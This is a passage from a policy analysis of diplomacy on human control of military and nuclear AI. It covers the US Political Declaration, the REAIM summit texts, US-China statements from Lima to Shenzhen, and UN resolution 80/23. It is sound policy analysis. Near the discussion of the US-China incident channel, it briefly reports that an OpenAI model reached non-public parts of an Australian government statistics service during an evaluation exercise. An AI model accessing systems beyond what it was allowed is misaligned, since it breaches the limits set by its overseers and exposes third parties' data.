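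Much of the Declaration was already American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI. They cite the reviews that a Pentagon directive requires for autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. The United States could therefore keep most of its promises without doing anything new, and the Declaration could change behaviour mainly in countries without such policies.

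Support grew quickly at first. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsers later in November 2023. The total reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and 58 by the end of 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun. Besides American allies, the endorsers included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic.

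### What the endorsers did next

In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries for the endorsers' first plenary meeting. The endorsers planned three working groups, to be chaired by the United States, Canada, Austria, Portugal and Bahrain. The assurance group covered testing, protection against errors and people's ability to override a system. The accountability group covered training and documentation, and the oversight group covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and bias. In October 2024 some of the endorsers described their work at a side event at the United Nations. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* summarises that work as exchanges between experts, sharing of best practices and help for countries with less capacity.

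This was more than many political declarations achieve, but it is hard to tell whether any armed force changed its practices. The promise to release "appropriate information" has no deadline, set format or body to receive the reports, so a government could keep it by issuing a press release.

National policies are not much better as evidence, because many predate the Declaration. France, for example, set up an agency for defence AI in 2024, after endorsing the Declaration, but *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) traces the agency to a strategy the French defence minister presented in 2019.

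Under President Trump, the United States appears to have let the Declaration fall into disuse without formally renouncing it. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, February 2026) refers to the capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and suggests that other countries take it over. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. In November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one a year earlier. The American delegation explained that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

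That objection does not apply to the Declaration, which created no institution and was written in Washington. The administration could easily have kept it going. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives the administration issued in June 2026 as more cautious about AI than its earlier policy. But executive orders and presidential memoranda do not commit other countries to anything.

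### Three summits, three documents

The State Department published its draft at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Companies, academics and campaigners took part alongside governments. Each of the three summits so far has produced its own document, separate from the American Declaration and also non-binding.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
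|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States that joined | 57 | 63, with nearly 100 countries taking part | 35 of the 85 attending, later 45 |
| United States | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| China | Joined | Did not join | Did not join |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Did not join |
| Nuclear weapons | No provision | Humans keep control | No provision |
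| Weapons of mass destruction generally | No provision | AI must not help them spread | No provision |

In the Call to Action, governments promised only to continue the discussion, and invited one another to write national strategies for military AI. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia joined, including China. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join.

The Blueprint for Action went further, calling for "human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) and so repeating the language of the 2022 pledge. About sixty states accepted this sentence in Seoul, ten months after it had disappeared from the American Declaration. Unless many governments changed their minds, Depp's explanation for its removal is therefore incomplete. It may have helped that South Korea hosted the summit with Kenya, the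 Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. The Blueprint also addressed a concern of states that worry more about the spread of nuclear weapons than about how their owners control them. Palayer and Bruun quote a passage on the "need to prevent AI technology" from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

That passage is the only one in the Declaration or the three summit documents that covers biological weapons, and it covers them only as part of the general category of weapons of mass destruction. It contains no measure governments could take against misuse of a language model or a biological design tool. When the Netherlands and South Korea took the Blueprint's ideas to the UN General Assembly later that year, they left weapons of mass destruction out of their resolution.

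China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the Blueprint, although it had joined the earlier document, which lacked the nuclear sentence. The headline of GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) presents this as a refusal to commit on nuclear weapons. But two months after the summit, in Lima, President Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the nuclear sentence was the reason China did not join, China probably objected to its breadth or to the setting rather than to the basic idea. China may instead have objected to any of the Blueprint's nineteen other actions.

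The organisers of the summit in A Coruña, Spain, wanted to move from principles to practice. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM 2026) calls on states to keep audit trails, report incidents, appoint an official in charge of responsible AI, and give operators a period of structured training before they use a system in operations. It also calls on governments to share information about national policies, consider arranging ways to communicate in a crisis, and explore visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security". Such visits would be a confidence-building measure rather than verification, because the host decides what visitors see.

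This text contains no reference to nuclear weapons. Its most relevant statement is that AI systems used in decision-making should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with a degree of human involvement that suits the context. This would cover software that advises a leader on nuclear options, but each state decides how much involvement is appropriate.

The omission appears to have been deliberate, since the drafters knew of a proposal on nuclear use. After the first summit, the Dutch government initiated a Global Commission on military AI, whose September 2025 report made five core recommendations, including a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. *Pathways to Action* takes note of the report, but *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, finds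 only two of the five recommendations in it, neither of them the nuclear one. The paper describes the nuclear omission as unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

That explains why the summit did not call for a treaty, but not why the sentence from Seoul disappeared, since Britain and France had accepted it twice and the United States was not going to sign anyway. States without nuclear weapons may have objected again, or the drafters may have left out anything that could keep a state from signing.

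### Why fewer states joined at A Coruña

Support fell, but by less than the first reports suggested. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed on the day. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40, and a later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45. By that last count, just over half of the countries attending joined, compared with a little under two thirds in Seoul.

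Several delegates and other attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS adds that in the preceding weeks Europeans had worried that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington are reluctant to sign principles it might oppose.

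The list of endorsers offers some support for this. Poland, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on it, although Grantland and colleagues count every EU member as an endorser of the American-led Declaration. All five are in the eastern part of NATO and depend heavily on American protection from Russia. They may have had other reasons for not signing, and the theory does not explain why Romania, Finland and Ukraine, which are at least as exposed to Russia, did sign.

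Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, gave Waldersee a different reason, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Her explanation is credible because the new document's requests were more specific than those of its predecessors. It is also discouraging for anyone who hoped that states would start with principles and gradually accept firmer commitments.

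The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments would like restrictions on military AI, but each fears that its adversaries will not accept the same limits. He said that Russia and China were "moving very fast". The dilemma is an obstacle to any agreement on military AI, but it presumably existed in 2024 too, so it does not by itself explain a drop since then.

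Waldersee's report contains no explanation from Washington or Beijing. The American objection to "global governance" at the UN three months earlier is probably the best guide to Washington's thinking, although it concerned a different text. Both countries sent delegations to A Coruña, but Horowitz and Kahn describe them as substantially smaller than those in Seoul.

Some observers have suggested that governments now prefer to discuss military AI at the UN. RSIS disagrees, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions as a complement to their own summits. Even so, governments other than the sponsors may have felt that one forum was enough. When RSIS published its analysis in late February 2026, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

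Some states moved toward the process. Norway and the Philippines both signed the text at A Coruña. Depp had named them in 2024 as priorities for American diplomacy because neither had endorsed the Declaration. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and had not endorsed the Declaration either, also signed. The A Coruña text has no nuclear provision, so Pakistan's signature did not commit it to human control of those weapons.

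### The argument over voluntary norms

Campaigners against autonomous weapons opposed the Declaration from the start. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for a decade, and *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes a clear majority as favouring binding rules. The United States opposes them, and the talks proceed by consensus, so a few states can block a result.

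Critics argue that guidelines for responsible use take the use itself for granted. In their view, a government that has signed the guidelines can present its weapons as responsible and answer calls for a ban by pointing to the principles it already follows. They also argue that the guidelines imply existing international law is adequate. The states that objected to the nuclear sentence in 2023 reasoned in much the same way.

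Defenders of the texts reply that armed forces are adopting AI whether or not diplomats agree on a treaty. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries mostly want to know how to use AI safely, and that without shared guidance each will proceed with whatever policies it has, "if any". They also warn that negotiators who concentrate on prohibitions may lose touch with the systems that armies use. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Kahn calls the Declaration "incredibly significant" and a practical path towards binding agreement. Steene and Jenks emphasise the Declaration's scope, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that advises commanders or merges intelligence. This point is strong for nuclear command, since most of the AI that might enter NC3 is of that kind.

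Events since then give little support to the charge that voluntary texts obstruct a treaty. The Geneva talks were stuck before the Declaration existed, and Palayer and Bruun report that in 2024 participants still could not agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules, took on a chair's role in the Declaration's working groups. Pakistan, which has proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, endorsed *Pathways to Action*. Both governments evidently think they can support voluntary norms without giving up on binding rules.

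The defenders' claim that the texts build shared practice is also open to doubt. Kahn describes the Declaration's provisions as common sense "that everyone would agree to", which helps to explain why so many governments endorsed it but also suggests that few of them needed to change what they were doing. Depp, who supports the Declaration, concedes that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". The working groups might have done more than that by teaching less experienced militaries how to test and audit their systems. But they depended on the United States to organise them, and the US administration changed less than a year after their first meeting.

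## The United States and China: leaders' statements from Lima to Shenzhen

China has not endorsed the American Declaration or the summit texts of 2024 and 2026. It has been more willing to deal directly with the United States. Two presidents can agree on a one-sentence promise when they meet, and no other government has a say in the wording.

### Lima, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, nine weeks before leaving office, President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government included the point about nuclear weapons in its own readout, so both governments have confirmed it. China had never made such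 a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

The idea was at least a year old by then. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, news reports predicted that they would promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they agreed only to start talks on AI. Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Geneva meeting as having stalled and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

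The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although the sentences around it do, so it applies equally to a system of fixed rules such as the Soviet Perimeter. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the "informing and executing" included in the three Western allies' 2022 pledge. Either country could run its warning centres entirely on software without breaking the Lima promise, even if that software gave the president a false report of an attack.

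"Affirmed the need" is also softer than the three allies' "we will", because a government can agree that something is necessary without saying what it is doing about it. The White House listed no next step for the nuclear sentence, did not define human control and named no officials who would work on a definition.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Shortly before Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged him to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) also wanted the two governments to have working-level experts "hammer out what implementation looks like in concrete terms". Trump and Xi do not appear to have done either. The Wire China reported that they signalled an interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to set up further talks between their governments. American media had reported three AI topics for the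 summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed that list, which did not include nuclear command.

The talks took shape in September, during Xi's three-day state visit to Washington. The two governments published nearly identical sentences about AI within a day of each other, which suggests that officials had negotiated them. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The countries set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

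| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Both leaders affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", to meet next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
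| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview) | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xi, as reported by Xinhua) |

The governments did not agree on what to call the subject. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, the Chinese had agreed to use his term too. But the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

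The new term, "superintelligence", is probably harmless, since American officials use it for AI in general. However, it normally means a system far more capable than any human, and a promise about such systems would not cover the software in today's command centres, let alone a Cold War alarm threshold. A later administration that wanted to get out of the promise could rely on this narrower meaning.

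The presidents sounded further apart than their officials' text suggested. Xi said in Washington that the two countries could and should ensure that AI's development was "always under human control". The same day, Trump posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described his post as a sign of continued opposition to guardrails.

### Shenzhen and the Bessent interview

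Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he gave a third wording: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes all three statements.

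No Chinese text appears to confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent described an agreement between both leaders about armed force, but this is a proposal by Xi about AI in general. Xi had also used nearly the same phrase about human control in Washington two months earlier, so its use here is weak evidence that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

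Bessent had some reason to play up the conversation. Reuters noted that the interview gave no specifics on trade, and officials had said before the trip that there would be no tariff agreements to announce. An understanding on military AI was one of the few results available. But Bessent had been central to the AI talks since at least September, and Beijing could easily have denied an outright invention. Most likely, the two presidents did say something of this kind and the wording is Bessent's own. If so, China has accepted an idea, but there is no agreed wording that anyone could hold it to.

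An unwritten understanding may also have suited Trump, who told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out nine days after the meeting.

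### How much each promise covers

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which no government has taken since 1945. The Shenzhen statement, if Bessent described it correctly, extends to conventional war, where armed forces already use AI every day. It is hard to say how far it extends, because Bessent gave three versions of it with different consequences.

Some warships have defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, the crew would have to approve each shot, or at least be able to stop it. If the rule covers only "major military actions", the defences can probably keep operating as before. The narrowest version, about launching an operation, would require a person to start an attack by a swarm of drones but would let the drones choose new targets once in the air.

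The word "major" is hardest to apply to cyber operations. Breaking into another country's military network kills nobody and may leave no visible damage, but if the network carries warnings of nuclear attack, the intrusion could be the most dangerous event of the conflict. A government could therefore classify such an operation as major or not, in good faith.

"Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", the word used in Lima. An officer who switches on a system in the morning is, in some sense, involved in everything it does that day, and Perimeter's duty officer would also have counted as involved.

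None of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding mentions nuclear weapons. Firing one is a major military action, so the understanding covers nuclear use by implication. That adds little to the Lima statement, and the understanding doesn't address the software that informs a nuclear decision. Its main benefit would be to keep an AI system from starting or widening a conventional fight, for example over Taiwan, that later turned nuclear. The Shenzhen understanding would therefore do more than the Lima statement if both countries kept to it, but there is much less evidence that they agreed to it.

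### Why China agreed

Neither Chinese account gives reasons, so any explanation has to rest on China's nuclear doctrine and on what outside analysts make of its diplomacy.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. For most of that time it had a small force, and it is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A country with that posture plans to absorb an attack and retaliate later, perhaps after hours or days. It does not need to decide while enemy missiles are in flight, so it gains little from letting a machine decide. The Communist Party also has a political reason to keep humans in charge of the decision. It insists on absolute command of the armed forces, and a computer able to launch missiles by itself would take authority away from Xi personally, since he chairs the military commission.

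The Lima promise therefore required very little of China. A broader promise might require more, because China's nuclear posture is changing. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building hundreds of missile silos, along with the satellites and radars for an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. Chinese leaders could still describe this as no first use, since the other side would have launched first. But if China launched on a false warning, like the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983, it would break its oldest nuclear promise by mistake.

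Early-warning counterstrike needs fast software to combine satellite and radar data. A text limited to "the decision" does not cover that software, but one that includes "informing and executing" would. This may help explain why Xi could accept the Lima sentence two months after China declined the broader one in Seoul. This is an inference, however, and the United States accepted both despite having the same kind of warning system.

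China also had diplomatic reasons. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggests that Xi may want an official dialogue on military AI to reduce the risk of miscalculation, unintended escalation or loss of control. It adds that in the wider AI talks he may also want to limit American efforts to hold back China's AI industry. Xi had already complained about American export controls in Lima, using the phrase "small yard, high fences". A government that wants those controls eased has an interest in looking like a responsible partner on AI. So far this has not worked, and the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

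*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is more suspicious, citing China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control with the United States and its poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. In July 2024, four months before Lima, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

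These explanations are compatible. The Lima statement did not require China to disclose anything about its forces, whereas arms control usually starts with an exchange of data. The country with fewer weapons has more to fear from such an exchange, because a small force survives partly by being hard to find. So China can sincerely want humans to control nuclear weapons and still reject every measure that would let the United States verify that they do.

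### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue before their presidents announced it. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the session took place during trade talks in the United States in September. Beijing evidently did not count the Geneva meeting under Biden as the first.

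Trade officials are an odd choice for talks that include nuclear risk, because a treasury secretary and a commerce ministry do not run nuclear forces and cannot say much about how a warning centre works. But they have regular access to each other and the attention of their presidents, which the Geneva delegations seem to have lacked. The arrangement also ties the AI talks to tariffs, so a trade dispute over soybeans, for example, could interrupt them.

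It is unclear whether the next session took place in November, as promised. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. Neither appears to have announced a separate session since. They could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue.

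Bessent had also set out an agenda in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary listed neither item.

The two governments have agreed to an incident channel, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it. Officials have not said who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert. A case from June 2026 shows why it is difficult to decide what to report. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached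 individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether the United States would have been obliged to alert Beijing. Reporting the intrusion would have been embarrassing, and leaving it out would probably have been harmless, but Chinese security officials who discovered it themselves might well have taken it for espionage.

The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem with accidents more specifically. In 1971, eight years after setting up their hotline, they agreed on when each had to notify the other. For example, each had to report signs of interference with missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche also drew on Cold War crisis contacts and argued that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria of this kind. EconoTimes, reporting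 LaRoche's argument, adds that without such criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Beijing has tended to withdraw military contacts when relations are bad, which is when Washington most wants them. The September summit may have helped a little. Besides the AI channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In a false nuclear alarm, a line between the armed forces would probably be more useful than one between trade officials.

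Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries' leaders have never met so often in a single year. Reuters expects the Miami meeting to deal with trade, chiefly import duties and the future of a tariff truce. Xinhua reported from Shenzhen that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship. That plan would be a natural place to record what they agreed about military AI, but neither government has said that it will do so.

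### Proposals for putting the principle into practice

Experts in both countries have tried to supply the detail that the presidents left out. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, proposed steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The same month, security experts from an unofficial dialogue between the two countries urged both governments to prepare for a crisis in which one country's AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation, and the other country's government has minutes to decide whether it is under attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that the group's work helps inform official discussions.

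The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the proposal as building on the Lima principle, but the proposal goes well beyond it. In the experts' scenario, the danger is that a machine's action could be mistaken for a government's. Nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so both countries could be keeping the Lima promise while the crisis unfolds. The Shenzhen statement would help only if the cyber operation counted as "major" and the software had obeyed its instructions.

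Two safeguards would fit such a case. Governments could require a person to approve any operation that might affect the other side's nuclear command, or rule such operations out. They could also agree to warn each other at once if one of their systems malfunctions. The other side may not believe the warning, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also blame a malfunction, and there would be very little time to find out which it was. A warning is more credible if the two countries have already exchanged a few about minor incidents and found them true.

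Chinese researchers have taken part in this work but doubt that it will get far. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025) of Tsinghua University responded to Melanie Sisson, an American scholar who had ranked the kinds of military AI crisis that the two countries might try to govern first. Xiao praised the ranking and agreed that China and the United States have a special responsibility in this field, but saw "significant challenges" to genuine dialogue under the current rivalry.

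American specialists disagree about how ambitious the AI dialogue with China should be. At a Brookings event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both views. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiated commitments.

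Their caution makes sense for most of AI, where the technology changes every few months and companies own much of it. It is less convincing for nuclear command, where governments own the equipment and the two presidents have already accepted the principle of human control. The working-level talks on nuclear operations that CNAS suggests would not require either side to count weapons or admit inspectors. Officers could begin by telling each other what they understand by "human control" and which steps in the chain of command it covers. The United States has published a partial answer in its policy, but China has not. China's answer would show whether the two governments understand the sentence agreed in Lima the same way.

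## The 2025 UN resolution on nuclear command and the 2026 treaty conference

The Lima statement covered two governments and the 2022 pledge covered three. In 2025 a group of countries without nuclear weapons tried to extend the principle of human control to every nuclear-armed state. They went to the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Mexico led the group, which also included Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries co-sponsored the draft resolution. The Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States had tested some of theirs on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

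The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. It has nine preamble paragraphs that give the reasons and four operative paragraphs that contain the requests.

### The reasons in the preamble

The UN General Assembly begins the preamble of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) with disarmament, reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them and adding that measures to reduce risk are no substitute. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" occurs four times in two pages. The sponsors presumably didn't want anyone to think the resolution approved of nuclear weapons as long as people control them. According to Depp, the same worry had led states without nuclear weapons to resist the nuclear sentence in the American Declaration of 2023.

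Two paragraphs then set out the dangers. One covers the risk that AI could weaken decision-makers' control, distort the information they rely on and leave them less time to respond, above all when they are deciding whether to launch. The other covers the technology itself, which can malfunction, let in intruders or produce "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact.

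The paragraph on technology is the weakest in the resolution. It lists "automation biases" among the flaws that affect training data and algorithm design, but automation bias is a human tendency to trust a machine too much, and it is a problem even when the machine is well designed. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate explained in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that malfunction and intrusion threaten digital systems in general, and that the wording might exaggerate the risk by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

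The Assembly next took note of the promises that nuclear-armed states had made. It quoted the Lima statement by China and the United States and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It also quoted the 2022 pledge on actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but attributed it only to France and Britain, although the United States had made it too. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states not credited with a promise.

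The last paragraph of the preamble covers the benefits of AI, mainly its use to verify disarmament and make it more transparent. The preamble does not mention that AI might make early warning more accurate, an omission that several governments later criticised.

### The four requests

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" extends the demand to systems that contain no AI, so a country that relied on a Cold War machine like the Soviet Perimeter would have to keep people in control of it. The demand also applies to command, control and communications as a whole, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even the 2022 pledge is arguably narrower, since it applies to "critical" actions and lets each government decide which those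 are.

The UN Security Council uses the verb "demands" when it intends to bind states. The General Assembly cannot bind them on a matter like this, so the paragraph is a recommendation in strong language. It also does not define control or oversight. Switzerland complained that the resolution did not address what is specific about human control in the nuclear field and left the follow-up work too vague.

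In paragraph 2, the most practical, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two principles: that NC3 systems containing AI will stay under human control and oversight, and that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked these states to tell other governments, voluntarily, in suitable forums and "without prejudice to national security", how they are putting the policies into practice. It set no deadline and appointed no one to review the responses.

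The second principle is hard to apply. In any country with early-warning satellites, software may raise the alarm that prompts leaders to confer about whether to retaliate. The software has then arguably initiated a decision, though the sponsors surely did not mean to ban automatic alarms. A narrower reading, under which software may not order a launch, is more sensible but adds little to paragraph 1.

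It is also unclear which countries paragraph 2 covers. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five that the treaty recognises. On that reading, the Assembly asked nothing of North Korea, even though that country has a 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes. But the resolution does not refer to the NPT's definition. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records that both India and North Korea described themselves as nuclear-weapon states in the committee on the day before the vote.

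If the paragraph covers only the five nuclear-weapon states, Russia would have the most to do, because it has published no such policy. China would also have some work to do, because it has affirmed a principle in a leaders' statement but has not explained how its forces carry it out. The United States, the United Kingdom and France could reply that they have already published a policy, but given the word "operationalizing", they could still be asked what their officers do differently.

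Paragraph 3 stresses the "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and at meetings of the parties to relevant treaties. Paragraph 4 places the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026, which lets the sponsors present another text but does not oblige anyone to adopt one.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

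The Assembly votes on disarmament texts twice, once in its First Committee, to which every member belongs, and again in plenary. The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The plenary vote a month later was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, one on AI's technical flaws and one on returning to the subject in 2026.

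| State | AI's technical flaws | Returning to the subject in 2026 | Whole text, committee | Whole text, plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
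| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote against |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Did not vote against |

The committee votes come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the nine opponents in the plenary vote. The number of abstentions was the same as in committee, so China, India and Pakistan probably abstained again.

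No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution in committee, and six of the nine voted against it. Argentina and Burundi were the only other states to vote against it there, and the Central African Republic joined them in plenary.

Military alliances explain most of the abstentions. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained in committee, while the four European Union members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour. Governments that depend on American nuclear protection had reason to avoid voting against Washington, but would also have found it awkward to vote against human control. Japan and South Korea, which have similar protection, abstained too. Australia also relies on it but voted in favour.

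The five countries that had hosted the Seoul summit a year earlier also split, although the summit's Blueprint had repeated the language of the 2022 pledge. Kenya and Singapore voted for the resolution, South Korea and the Netherlands abstained, and Britain voted against. Their votes probably had more to do with the rest of the text and who had written it than with a change of mind about the principle.

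### Why states that had promised human control voted no

After the committee vote, France spoke on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments gave only one reason for opposing the resolution, that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 pledge almost word for word.

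The criticism is fair, since the preamble covers the benefits of AI for disarmament but not for warning or communications. But it cannot fully explain the votes against the resolution, because other governments made the same criticism and still voted in favour or abstained. Australia and Switzerland wanted more about the opportunities and voted in favour. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities as its reason.

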